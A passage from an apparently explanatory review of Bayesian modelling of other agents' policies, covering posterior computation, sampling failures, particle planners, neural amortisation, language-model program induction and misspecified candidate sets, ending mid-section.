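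Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays in the leading group throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w₀(μ). They also show that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero, and that an event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. The guarantees are loose. For two actions, three equal candidates and α = 0.01, the true policy stays in the group with probability at least 0.97, but the limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is 168 million. For the same candidates, the limit on the average's total log loss was 1.1.

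The imitator did much better than this in a simulated travel agency. Its demonstrator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients by setting four yes-or-no features, and the imitator considered about half a million candidate policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Most steps involved no client request, so it asked for help on roughly 4 per cent of the steps that called for a recommendation.

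Alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected, in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, that the number of questions could become enormous. Suppose there are N candidates and N decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. At one decision, all the wrong candidates recommend the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong candidate disagrees with the rest. The imitator cannot tell which kind of decision it faces, so it must ask every time, and the number of questions grows with 1/w₀(μ) instead of its logarithm.

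The reply was that ordinary observations would refute a large share of the wrong candidates at once, so the number of questions would grow only logarithmically at first. The difficulty would be candidates that predict well for a long time and then fail at a critical moment. For deterministic candidates, another participant sketched a rule of asking only when the vote is close enough for the late-failing ones to have changed its outcome. If these have a total prior weight of at most ε and the true policy has at least δ, the number of questions is roughly ln(1/ε) + ε/δ. Nobody in the discussion knew how large ε/δ would be in practice, and Christiano thought it might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

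## Why is the posterior hard to compute, and how is it approximated?

A learner can rarely apply Bayes' rule to policies exactly. There are usually too many candidate policies to list, and when information is hidden, the posterior loses the simple form that lets the learner update it by counting. Finding a good reply takes more computation still. Most programs therefore keep a limited sample of policies, search for the most likely one, or train a neural network in advance to predict from a history. These approximations can fail without warning, since a small sample can make a learner almost certain of the wrong policy.

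### Too many policies to list

Suppose an agent can be in any of 20 states and has 4 actions in each. It then has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹². A computer that stored one weight per policy and updated a million weights per second would need nearly 13 days to process one observation. The number of policies is far larger even in a small game like Leduc hold'em, which is played with six cards and used in research. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) counts 936 information sets (situations a player can tell apart) in this game. Half of them belong to each player and each offers at least two actions, so each player has more than 10¹⁴⁰ deterministic policies.

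The posterior can be easy to compute even when there are many possible policies. If the learner always sees the other agent's state, and its beliefs about different states are independent, it only needs to keep a count for each action in each state. With 20 states and 4 actions, 80 counts describe a belief over every policy, including those that randomise.

When the prior treats states as independent, the learner can't use an observation in one state to learn about the others. Southey and colleagues point out that a player of Texas hold'em will almost never meet the same information set twice, so most counters would stay at their initial values. For that game they used a prior that derives a complete policy from ten parameters, so the learner can use one hand to predict play in later ones. This prior links the learner's beliefs about different situations, so the learner can no longer update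 them by counting.

### What a folded hand does to the posterior

Hidden cards cause the same problem even in small games. In Kuhn poker, the deck is a King, a Queen and a Jack, and each of two players holds one card. Suppose the learner has the King and bets, and the opponent folds without showing its card. The opponent was equally likely to have been dealt the Queen or the Jack. If it folds to a bet with probability f_Q when it has the Queen and f_J when it has the Jack, the likelihood of the fold is ½f_Q + ½f_J.

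If the learner had seen a Queen, the factor would have been f_Q alone, and the update would have added one to a counter. When the card is hidden, the factor is a sum, and adding one to a counter can't record it. After n such folds, the likelihood contains this sum raised to the power n. Multiplying it out gives 2ⁿ products, one for each way of assigning Queens and Jacks to the folded hands, which is more than a million products after twenty folds.

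For poker in general, Southey and colleagues write the likelihood of a folded hand as

$$P(\text{hand}\mid\beta)\;\propto\;\sum_{D}\prod_{i}\beta(b_i\mid D,z_i)$$

where β is the opponent's policy, D runs over the cards it could have held, b_i is its i-th action and z_i is the public record at that moment. In Texas hold'em, an opponent who folds before any shared cards appear could have held any of 1,225 two-card hands. Twenty of those folds expand to about 6 × 10⁶¹ products.

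Many of the products are identical, so an exact method can group them. In the Kuhn example, each product depends only on how many of the n folds came from a Queen, which leaves n + 1 terms, each multiplied by a binomial coefficient. Ganzfried and Sun use this kind of grouping for their game in which the opponent bets big or small with a hidden King or Jack. With 101 big bets and 100 small ones, the sum has 10,302 terms, and the calculation took 19 milliseconds. Their formula omits the binomial coefficients, but in their symmetrical experiment the best reply is the same either way.

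Rounding errors became a problem before running time did. When Ganzfried and Sun drew the number of bets of each size at random from 1 to 200, the program divided zero by zero in 29 per cent of trials. With up to 1,000 bets of each size, it failed in 97 per cent. In larger games, the number of grouped terms also becomes unmanageable again, because it grows exponentially with the number of hidden states and actions, though only polynomially with the number of hands. Ten possible hidden cards and three actions, each observed 50 times, would produce about 2 × 10³⁰ terms.

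One of their examples shows how little a hidden card teaches. The learner's counters stand at 10 big bets and 3 small ones for the King, and at 4 and 9 for the Jack. The opponent then makes a big bet and hides its card. Given these counters, the card was a Jack with probability 4/14. The learner's estimate that the opponent bets big with a Jack is therefore

$$\tfrac{10}{14}\times\tfrac{4}{13}+\tfrac{4}{14}\times\tfrac{5}{14}\approx 0.322$$

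It was 0.308 before the bet and would have risen to 0.357 if the learner had seen the Jack. The update also links the learner's beliefs about the two cards, and separate counters cannot record that link.

### The cost of a reply

Against one known policy, a program can find a best response to the next game in a single pass through the game tree. Planning over many rounds is harder because the learner's actions affect what it will learn, and its future beliefs affect what it should do. The learner's belief becomes part of the state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018), in *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, recall that solving POMDPs exactly is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of rounds, a class of problems with no known efficient method, and that no algorithm can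 solve every case when the number of rounds is unlimited.

The learner may also be unable to see what the other agent sees. A policy's action probabilities depend on the agent's history, so the learner must then track the histories the other agent might have had. If each round could add any of ten action-observation pairs, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after twenty rounds.

### Weighting a fixed set of samples

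The simplest approximation is importance sampling. Before play begins, the learner draws K policies β₁, …, β_K from its prior. It then applies Bayes' rule to these policies alone, starting them with equal weights. To estimate the posterior average of any quantity g, such as the probability of the opponent's next action, it computes

$$\mathbb{E}[g(\beta)\mid O]\;\approx\;\frac{\sum_{k}P(O\mid\beta_k)\,g(\beta_k)}{\sum_{k}P(O\mid\beta_k)}$$

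where O stands for everything observed so far. The prior does not appear in the formula because it has already done its work, in deciding which policies the learner drew.

Hidden cards now add little computation. Each β_k is a fully specified policy, so its f_Q and f_J are known numbers, and the learner averages them. In Southey and colleagues' program, the computation per hand was proportional to the number of samples and did not depend on how long the match had lasted.

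For a fixed set of observations, the estimate approaches the true posterior average as K grows. But if K stays fixed and observations accumulate, fewer samples fit them. The second player in Kuhn poker has six action probabilities to estimate. Suppose the data narrow each one to a tenth of its range. Under a uniform prior, a randomly drawn policy has a one-in-a-million chance of falling inside all six ranges, so 1,000 samples almost certainly include none that do. The weights still sum to one, and nearly all of the weight goes to whichever sample fits best, even if it fits poorly. Statisticians call this collapse or degeneracy, and it happened to Southey and colleagues' samples in Leduc hold'em.

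A standard check is the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals K when all the weights are equal and falls to one when a single policy has all the weight. A low value means that the learner's average depends on very few policies, but it doesn't show whether those policies are close to the truth.

### Samples that never find the true policy

Ganzfried formalizes this weakness. He calls a method consistent if its model of an unchanging opponent approaches the opponent's true policy over many rounds, regardless of which policies the method sampled. He uses two Rock-Paper-Scissors examples to prove that the sampled Bayesian best response is not consistent.

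In the first case, the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The learner has sampled the policies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Its model is always a weighted average of these three, so it never gives Rock a probability above 0.5. It will underestimate the probability of Rock by at least 0.3, however many rounds it watches.

Ganzfried gives two reasons why adding the three deterministic policies to the sample doesn't solve the problem, even though every mixture would then equal some weighted average of the sampled policies. Games with several decisions have exponentially many deterministic policies, and his second example shows that the method can fail even when some weighted average equals the true policy.

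In this example, the opponent plays each of three moves with probability 1/3, and the samples are A = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), B = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and C = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their simple average equals the true policy. If the three moves have appeared equally often after t rounds, each sample's weight is proportional to the product of its three probabilities, raised to the power t/3. The product is 0.032 for A, 0.018 for B and 0.030 for C.

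| Rounds | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Forecast for Rock, Paper, Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.655 | 0.002 | 0.343 | 0.20, 0.37, 0.43 |
| 300 | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 |

The learner's forecast starts out perfect and gets worse as evidence accumulates. After 300 rounds the weight of C relative to A is (0.030/0.032)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0016. Bayes' rule weights each policy by how well it alone explains all the rounds, and an average of several policies is not among the hypotheses. The weight therefore moves to the sample with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. A's divergence is 0.049 nats per round and C's is 0.070, and a gap of 0.02 nats per round is enough to make the posterior nearly certain within a few hundred rounds.

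The original prior did not rule out the true policy, but the sampling omitted it, so a learner with sound beliefs ended up with a misspecified set of candidates.

A wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a bad reply. In the first example, the learner's model settles on (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Paper is the best response to both this model and the true policy, so the learner earns as much as it would have if it had known the true policy. In the second example, the learner always plays Scissors and expects to win 0.2 points per round, but it breaks even, as it would with any reply against this opponent.

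### Searching for the likeliest policy

Ganzfried's alternative abandons the samples and searches the whole space of policies for the posterior's mode, the point where its density is highest. It describes the opponent by a realization plan, in which y_r is the number for action sequence r. The program then maximizes the logarithm of the posterior density,

$$\sum_{r}(\alpha_r-1)\ln y_r\;+\;\sum_{t}\ln\Big(\sum_{r\in o_t}q_r\,y_r\Big)$$

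over all valid plans. The first sum comes from the prior, whose parameters α_r act much like starting counters. The second has one term for each hand played. In that term, o_t is the set of sequences that fit what the learner saw in hand t, and q_r is the relative chance of the deal that each one requires.

The hidden cards stay inside the logarithm, so nothing has to be multiplied out. The logarithm of a weighted sum of unknowns is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. A sum of concave functions is also concave, so if every α_r is at least one, any local maximum of the objective is a global maximum, and moving uphill leads to it. (This is a convex optimisation problem, since maximizing a concave function is the same as minimizing its negative, which is convex.) After each uphill step, the program moves to the nearest valid realization plan before taking the next. Ordinary action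 probabilities would not give the same guarantee in general, because a hidden sequence of two actions would put a product of two unknowns inside the logarithm.

A single folded hand is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the prior counters in Kuhn poker are two for folding and two for calling with each card, and the learner's King has just made an unseen Queen or Jack fold. The objective is

$$\ln f_Q+\ln(1-f_Q)+\ln f_J+\ln(1-f_J)+\ln\!\big(\tfrac12 f_Q+\tfrac12 f_J\big)$$

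The posterior peaks at f_Q = f_J = 0.6, up from 0.5 before the fold. If the learner had seen a Queen, the peak would be at f_Q = 2/3 and f_J = 0.5.

Convergence to the true policy still requires observations that identify it. In Kuhn poker, a learner can get these by sometimes betting and sometimes checking with each card. Both cards are revealed when a bet is called or both players check. Because the learner knows how often each card is dealt, it can infer from the hands it sees how often the opponent did something else with the same card. In Ganzfried and Sun's King and Jack game, the learner can infer only the average of the two betting rates from the bets, and no method could separate them. Where the observations are sufficient, Ganzfried proves that the exact posterior also narrows to the true policy, which confirms that the failures in Rock-Paper-Scissors came from the sampling and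 not from Bayes' rule.

In the Kuhn poker experiment described earlier, this program earned 0.573 per hand, against 0.557 for the best of the three ten-sample methods and 0.576 for a perfect reply. It overtook the sampling methods within the first hundred hands, and their earnings barely improved after the first few hundred.

The margin is smaller than the theory might suggest. The Nash equilibrium strategy that did best against each opponent earned 0.173, so the Bayesian best response with ten samples achieved about 95 per cent of the possible improvement on it. Ten is also a very small sample, and Southey and colleagues had used 1,000. But an opponent in Kuhn poker can act in only six situations, and Ganzfried expects the number of samples needed for good play to grow exponentially with the size of the game tree. He expects his own method to scale as well as other convex problems do, but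 hasn't yet shown this in a larger game.

Unlike sampling, the new method returns only one policy, with no indication of how uncertain it is, so it can't supply the varied draws that Thompson sampling or a simulation of the next ten rounds would need. Replying to this policy, the posterior mode, may also get a lower payoff than replying to the posterior mean while data are scarce. With a second opponent, the problem again contains products of unknowns and is no longer convex.

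### Replacing samples that no longer fit

Ganzfried doubts that drawing new samples from the prior would help a learner whose samples have collapsed, because weighting a new policy means going back over every hand played so far. That takes as much computation as tracking the policy from the start. Most new samples would also fit no better than the old ones.

Sequential Monte Carlo methods build new samples from the old ones that fit best. After weighting the samples, the program draws a new set of the same size, choosing each old sample with probability equal to its weight. High-weight samples are copied several times, and low-weight ones disappear. The program then shifts each copy slightly at random so that the copies spread out over nearby policies. This step is an approximation because each shifted policy was selected using the weight of the policy it was copied from, not its own.

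Han and Gmytrasiewicz apply the idea to agents that reason. Their learner samples complete descriptions of the other agent, including its beliefs, how it thinks the world works and what it wants, then works out how such an agent would act, instead of sampling action probabilities directly. They tested this on a two-player version of the tiger game, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Each player can listen for growls, for a small penalty, or open a door. Eight numbers describe the other player: its initial belief, four probabilities for how the tiger moves and how reliable the growls are, and three rewards.

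The learner began with 2,000 samples, drawing the probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and the rewards uniformly between −200 and 200. After 50 rounds, the average of its samples was close to the true value for all eight numbers. For instance, it estimated the accuracy of the other player's hearing at 0.82 (true value 0.85) and the penalty for meeting the tiger at −99.23 (true value −100).

That match is less impressive than it looks. Halving all of an agent's rewards leaves its best policy unchanged, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the penalty is 100 or 50. A uniform distribution between −200 and 0 also averages −100, and three of the five true probabilities equalled the prior's average of 0.5. The forecasts are better evidence, because over ten runs with each of three kinds of opponent, the learner made clearly fewer errors in predicting actions than a frequency-based method.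 That method did better than assuming random play.

The approach takes a lot of computation because the program has to solve a planning problem to predict what each sampled agent would do. Han and Gmytrasiewicz tested it in a two-player setting where the learner modelled an opponent who treated the learner's actions as noise. They report that computational demands limited experiments with deeper reasoning.

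### Sampling histories along with policies

When the other agent's observations are hidden, a sample needs to include more than a policy. In *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning in Large Partially Observable Environments*, Schwartz and Kurniawati's planner, BAPOSGMCP, uses samples, called particles, that each combine a state of the world, a policy for the other agents and a history of what everyone has seen and done. The planner uses the history to work out what the sampled policy would do next, and a large set of particles approximates the joint posterior over states, policies and histories.

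To choose an action, the planner simulates many possible futures. Each simulation starts from a randomly drawn particle and keeps its policy to the end, which preserves the dependence between one round and the next. The other agents act as that policy dictates. For its own moves, the planner builds a tree of possible histories, and after history h it tries the action a with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+c\,P(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

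Q is the average payoff that followed this action in earlier simulations, N is the number of visits, c sets how much the planner explores, and P is an initial guess at which actions are good. After the last simulation, the planner takes the action it tried most often.

BAPOSGMCP uses thousands of draws to predict what the other agents might do, then picks one action that does well on average across them, whereas Thompson sampling responds to a single draw. Because the simulated futures include what the planner would observe, its estimate of an action's value also includes the benefit of learning whom it is playing against.

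The guess P comes from a meta-policy. Before the game, the program plays its candidate policies against one another and records the average payoffs. During the search, it favours the policies that earned the most against whichever candidates currently seem likely.

After each real observation, the planner keeps the particles whose simulated observation matched it. If the observation was unusual, few or none may be left, a problem known as particle deprivation. The planner then runs old particles forward again and keeps those that produce the right observation. Schwartz and Kurniawati let it discard at most 1,000 failed attempts, after which it accepted particles that did not match. In some tests, planners with 1,000 simulations per move hit this limit more often than planners with fewer and ended up with less accurate beliefs, apparently because of the mismatched particles.

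They tested the planner on four grid-world tasks: driving without collisions, gathering food, escaping a pursuer and hunting prey as a team. The largest had four agents, about 10¹⁴ states and 10⁸ possible observations, but only four or five candidate policies or teams, which always included the true one. With enough simulations, the planner did at least as well as every comparison method that didn't know the true policy in advance. In driving and pursuit, it approached the score of a player who did know. The probability it gave to the true policy usually rose during an episode, but the average never reached 1. In the food-gathering task, the planner couldn't tell the candidates apart at all, yet it predicted the other agents' actions fairly well, presumably because the candidates behaved similarly.

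*Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023) presents an expanded version, POTMMCP. The paper proves that as the number of simulations grows, the planner's estimate of the reward it can get converges to within a small chosen error of the best possible value, given its prior and candidate policies. The proof requires the planner to give every action some chance of being tried, even actions the meta-policy would never choose.

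The planner had between 0.1 and 20 seconds per move, with 100 particles for each second. At 20 seconds it searched about 13 moves ahead, while the leading earlier method, adapted to the same tasks, searched about 5. It outscored that method in every task when both had the same time. It still did well when Schwartz and colleagues raised the number of candidates to 15 in two of the tasks. Adding candidates does not make a simulation slower, but the planner needs more particles to represent them all, unless many of the candidates behave alike.

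### Training a network to do the updating

Particle methods do all their computation during the game, whereas amortised inference does most of it beforehand, by training a neural network to map histories to posteriors. Each update during play then takes one pass through the network.

*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MeLIBA, which trains a neural network on many games against agents drawn from the prior. The network's encoder takes the history so far and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian over a few hidden numbers that describe the other agent. Some of these numbers represent the agent's permanent character, and others represent its current state of mind. The decoder takes values for these numbers and predicts the agent's future actions. Each set of values therefore works as a policy,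 so drawing values from the Gaussian is a form of posterior sampling.

Training rewards the network for accurate predictions and penalises it for the KL divergence between each new posterior and the one before, which discourages it from changing the posterior more than the evidence requires. No one has to supply a likelihood or list the candidates. But the quality of the posterior depends on the training, and the network isn't guaranteed to produce a sensible posterior for an agent unlike those it was trained on.

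A third part of the system chooses the learner's actions. It receives the mean and standard deviation, so it can account for how uncertain the learner is. Zintgraf and colleagues compared this with LIOM, an existing method that bases its actions on a single draw from the posterior. They used the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 1 point each, and if neither does, they lose 1 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets nothing and the other gets 8.

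Depending on its type, the opponent swerved after the learner had swerved one, two or three times in a row. In a match of 13 rounds, the best plan is to swerve until the opponent does, which reveals its type, and then drive straight whenever it is about to swerve. MeLIBA learned this plan. One of its hidden numbers came to represent the opponent's type and another came to count swerves, although the network was not explicitly trained to track either.

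LIOM did poorly, but it also lacked a model of opponents that react to past rounds. A reduced version of MeLIBA with a similar limitation also failed to solve the game but did much better than LIOM, and the researchers concluded that LIOM did worse because it acted on a single draw. Results from a second game, in which two players collected coloured coins on a grid and the learner had to work out which colour its partner preferred, did not support this conclusion. LIOM and both versions of MeLIBA scored between 10.0 and 10.2, while a network that received the same history but was never trained to predict its partner scored 7.7. Learning to predict the partner therefore improved the score in this game, but using the full posterior instead of a single draw made almost no difference.

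### Later networks, with and without a posterior

If the learner knows which teams it might join, the network can output a probability for each one. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's past experience with each combination of team and task, then trains a classifier to identify the combination from the agent's own actions and observations. A classifier trained to minimise log loss learns to output the posterior probability of each label given the history, with the label's share of the training data as its prior. The agent never needs to see its teammates' actions or the full state of the world, even during training.

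An earlier method that applied Bayes' rule to explicit tables handled at most 4,831 states and took up to 12 hours to compute its replies. Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes on foraging and hunting tasks with up to 970,200 states and 2¹²⁵ possible observations, and report that it could identify the team and the task well enough to help. RecBayes acts by mixing the replies it has learned for each combination of team and task, weighting each reply by the probability of its combination. Choosing an action from this mixture is equivalent to drawing a combination from the posterior at every step and playing the matching reply. RecBayes is therefore a form of Thompson sampling, and because it redraws at each step, it can switch between conflicting replies.

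Other recent systems drop the explicit posterior. StratFormer, the poker program by Caen and colleagues, is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It takes as input the record of play and running totals of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation. It first plays an equilibrium strategy while learning to predict the opponent, then learns to shift towards best responses, going further against weaker opponents. Any beliefs it has about the opponent's policy are implicit in the network's internal activity.

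In Leduc hold'em, against 12 opponents it had not trained against, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds (poker's usual unit of stakes) per hand more than the equilibrium strategy. A single reckless opponent accounted for almost two thirds of the total gain, and without it the average falls to 0.041. StratFormer did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four of the twelve, all milder versions of their types. It did worst against an opponent that called slightly too often, where it fell 0.171 short of the equilibrium strategy. It also fell 0.050 short when the opponent was playing the equilibrium.

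A network trained to predict play can also simulate it. The agent in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) first learns from 200,000 recorded matches between random players of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. To choose a move, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds many times. Each simulated action is fed back into the network before it produces the next, which has the same effect as updating a posterior inside the simulation. If the network's predictions are accurate, the simulated rounds depend on each other in the right way, even though the agent never samples a policy.

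A general-purpose language model can do something similar without special training. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) studies repeated negotiations, where retraining a model after every meeting would need too much data and take too long. The learner instead gives a language model the record of past negotiations and prompts it to play the opponent. When the opponent's response is uncertain, the model's predictions are biased towards outcomes that favour the learner, unlike those of a well-calibrated posterior. The model also imitates the opponent's average past behaviour, as fictitious play does, and so treats the opponent as if it never changed. The paper nevertheless proves that a learner built on such averages can adapt to an opponent whose policy shifts over time.

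## Where do the candidate policies come from, and what happens if the true one is missing?

Candidate policies can come from an expert, a library of trained agents, a set of goals the other agent might have, or a language model that writes programs. None of these sources guarantees that the true policy is on the list. When it is missing, the posterior usually concentrates on the candidate closest to it, and the learner can become almost certain of a policy the agent has never followed. Statistical tests, an extra candidate that stands for "none of these", and cautious replies all offer some protection, but each has a drawback when the true policy is on the list.

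### Experts, trained agents and assumed goals

The most direct source of candidate policies is a human expert on the task, who can write each one as a short program. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) analyses a learner that receives its list of candidates from such an expert.

A library can also hold a ready-made reply to each candidate, so the learner doesn't have to compute one during play. In *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) designed six opponents for a simple soccer game and used reinforcement learning to train a reply to each in advance. The candidates themselves can be trained agents too, as in the Hanabi study below.

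If the learner has some idea of what the other agent wants, it can derive policies from goals. In an example from *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), Ali picks a bar after work with probability proportional to exp(quality − distance from his office). Zoe doesn't know where he works, but she can infer it from the bar he picks. Suppose there are two equally good bars, one 1 unit from City Hall and 3 from the university, and the other 3 from City Hall and 1 from the university. If Ali works at City Hall, he goes to the nearer bar with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If Zoe starts out thinking the two workplaces equally likely and then meets Ali at the bar near City Hall, her probability that he works at City Hall rises to 0.88. She should then expect him to choose the same bar the next evening with probability 0.79.

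Each possible workplace gives Zoe a complete policy for Ali, so she can predict what he will do even when a new bar opens. But she has to know how he weighs a bar's quality against its distance, and in harder tasks this approach takes a lot of computation, as it did in the tiger game.

### Programs written by a language model

Much everyday behaviour follows routines, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer can predict such behaviour without working out anyone's goals. The paper's system, ROTE, gives a language model a record of an agent's actions and asks for short Python programs that would do the same, normally collecting 30 of them.

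Each program picks one action in each situation. ROTE gives that action probability 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others, so one wrong prediction doesn't eliminate a program. With six actions and ε = 0.1, a wrong prediction makes a program's likelihood 45 times lower than a right one would. A program's prior weight is the probability with which the language model generated its text. ROTE multiplies this by the likelihood of the observed actions and predicts the action whose programs have the most total weight. It also replaces programs that predicted none of the observed actions.

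This only approximates Bayes' rule, because the language model reads the record before it writes, so the observations affect both the prior and the likelihood and are counted twice. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), which uses weighted samples of programs for other purposes, points out another complication: a language model assigns probabilities to texts, and different texts can produce the same behaviour. The probability of a behaviour is therefore spread over many texts, most of which a small sample will miss.

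Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with walls and coloured blocks, where agents followed ten hand-written scripts such as patrolling clockwise. In a second test, ten people acted out the scripts. A third test used a household simulator, where ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools a robot driven by a language model would use next. The table gives the share of actions each method predicted correctly, using the language model and settings that worked best for it.

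| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Asking a language model directly | Inferring goals (AutoToM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household robot, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% |

The grid world has six actions, so a random guess is right 17 per cent of the time. Both rivals therefore predicted people about as well as chance, and ROTE did about twice as well. The comparison with AutoToM is weak evidence against inferring goals, because AutoToM scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, which suggests a technical failure. In a separate comparison, ROTE predicted people's next actions about as accurately as 25 human observers did. The observers were better at predicting goal-directed scripts, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, while ROTE was better at some repetitive ones.

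Averaging over all 30 programs was no more accurate than using only the most likely one. The programs are nearly deterministic, so a few correct and incorrect predictions give one of them most of the weight.

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) set language models the harder task of writing a single program that reproduces a hidden policy. It used 75 hidden policies from five games, and the longest policy had more than 400 lines of code. In each of five rounds, the model watched 20 matches, could write up to five opponents to provoke informative behaviour, and then revised its program. Twelve models closed between 34 and 72 per cent of the gap between a simple starter program and the hidden policy.

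Rahmani and colleagues also tried a version of ROTE's Bayesian method in which the model wrote five programs after one round of observation. They scored the actions on a scale from 0 (identical to the hidden policy's) to 1 (completely different). GPT-5 scored 0.15 when it revised its program and 0.23 with the Bayesian method, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.23 and 0.28. This suggests that five first guesses seldom include a very good program. It doesn't show that Bayes' rule is a poor way to weigh programs, because the revised programs drew on more observations. Better tools and more reasoning helped a lot, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.08 with both.

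### Identifying a partner in Hanabi

Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves often develop private conventions, which makes them poor partners for anyone else. One example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited supply of hints to help one another play cards in the right order, for at most 25 points. Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022) assembled seven Hanabi agents in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*. Four are hand-written programs (Holmesbot, Valuebot, Iggi and Piers), and three were trained by reinforcement learning (Rainbow and two versions of MAPPO). The MAPPO versions differ only in the random seed used in training, yet they score 23 to 24 points with their own copies and only 15 or 16 with each other.

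Their learner has all seven policies in its library and has to find out which one its partner is using. It can't see its own cards, but the partner can and acts on them, so the learner has to infer the policy and the hand together. Gibbs sampling is a standard way to do this by drawing each unknown in turn while holding the other fixed. After each of the partner's actions, the learner does the following:

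1. It draws a possible hand for itself, given the action and its current estimate of the partner's policy.
2. It removes any policy that gives the action a probability close to zero.
3. It draws a policy, given the action and the hand it has just drawn.
4. It takes the policy it has drawn most often so far as its new estimate, and plays a copy of that policy.

This learner makes one pass of draws per turn, whereas ordinary Gibbs sampling would repeat the draws many times before using them. Each draw also starts from equal probabilities and uses only the latest action as evidence. The tally in the last step therefore adds evidence from different turns instead of multiplying it, as Bayes' rule would.

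The table shows average scores over many games. The third column is for a learner that has the partner's policy in its library, and the fourth is for one that has only the other six. The last column shows the score the learner would get by using the best of those six from the start.

| Partner | With its own copy | Policy in library | Policy left out | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
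| MAPPO, first version | 24.0 | 23.0 | 10.4 | 16.4 |
| MAPPO, second version | 23.4 | 21.7 | 11.9 | 15.7 |
| Rainbow | 22.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 | 16.3 |
| Valuebot | 18.5 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.4 |
| Piers | 17.2 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 12.8 |
| Iggi | 17.0 | 16.1 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| Holmesbot | 15.8 | 13.8 | 13.3 | 17.5 |

With the right policy in its library, the learner averaged 18.1 points, compared with 7.8 for picking a policy at random and keeping it. Leaving the right policy out reduced the average to 11.6, still twice the average for a random choice from the other six. In most games the learner ended up with the policy that worked best with its partner, but often only after losing points or the whole game. Zand and colleagues found that letting the learner carry its choice over through a short series of games raised its average to 14.4, close to the 15.6 for the best available policy.

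The scores also show that copying the identified policy isn't always the best reply. Holmesbot scores higher with Valuebot than with another Holmesbot, so a learner that correctly identifies Holmesbot and copies it still picks an inferior reply.

### When the agent keeps changing type

Whether a learner should multiply or add its evidence depends on the agent it is predicting. Multiplying fails if the agent redraws its type every round, as the first section showed, but adding can fail when the type never changes. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy work out when each rule is reliable.

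If the agent keeps one type, multiplying eventually gives correct forecasts, even if the type is never identified. If the agent draws a new type each round, adding recovers the true proportions of the types, provided that the average overlap between types (how much they choose the same actions) and the average randomness of each type's choices both shrink to zero over time. In effect, it must be possible to tell from each action which type produced it.

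Suppose half the draws give a type that always plays A, and half give a type that plays A or B with equal probability. A then appears in 75 per cent of rounds. Adding the probabilities each type assigned to the observed actions gives the first type an average of 0.75 per round and the second 0.5, so the learner concludes that the split is 60 to 40 when it is 50 to 50.

Adding can also miss correlations between agents' types. If two agents always have opposite types, a learner that adds evidence for each agent separately will give all four combinations a probability of 1/4, including the two that never occur. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy propose a "correlated posterior" that multiplies the probabilities of the agents' actions within each round and then adds across rounds. This posterior converges to the true frequencies of the combinations under the same two conditions, but for three other agents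 with ten types each, it requires 1,000 weights instead of 30.

An agent that redraws its type every round still follows a single policy, which is a mixture of the types. Multiplying fails because that mixture is not among the candidates. A learner could fix this by making every possible mixture a candidate. In the example, a mixture with share x of the first type plays A with probability x + (1 − x)/2, so if the agent plays A 75 per cent of the time, the posterior approaches x = 0.5, the correct split. The computation is harder, though, for the same reason as with hidden cards in poker.

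### Growing certain of the wrong policy

Misspecification means that the true policy is not among the candidates. Over a long run, the logarithm of the odds between two candidates grows at a steady average rate:

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{w_t(\pi_1)}{w_t(\pi_2)}\;\to\;D(\mu\,\|\,\pi_2)-D(\mu\,\|\,\pi_1)$$

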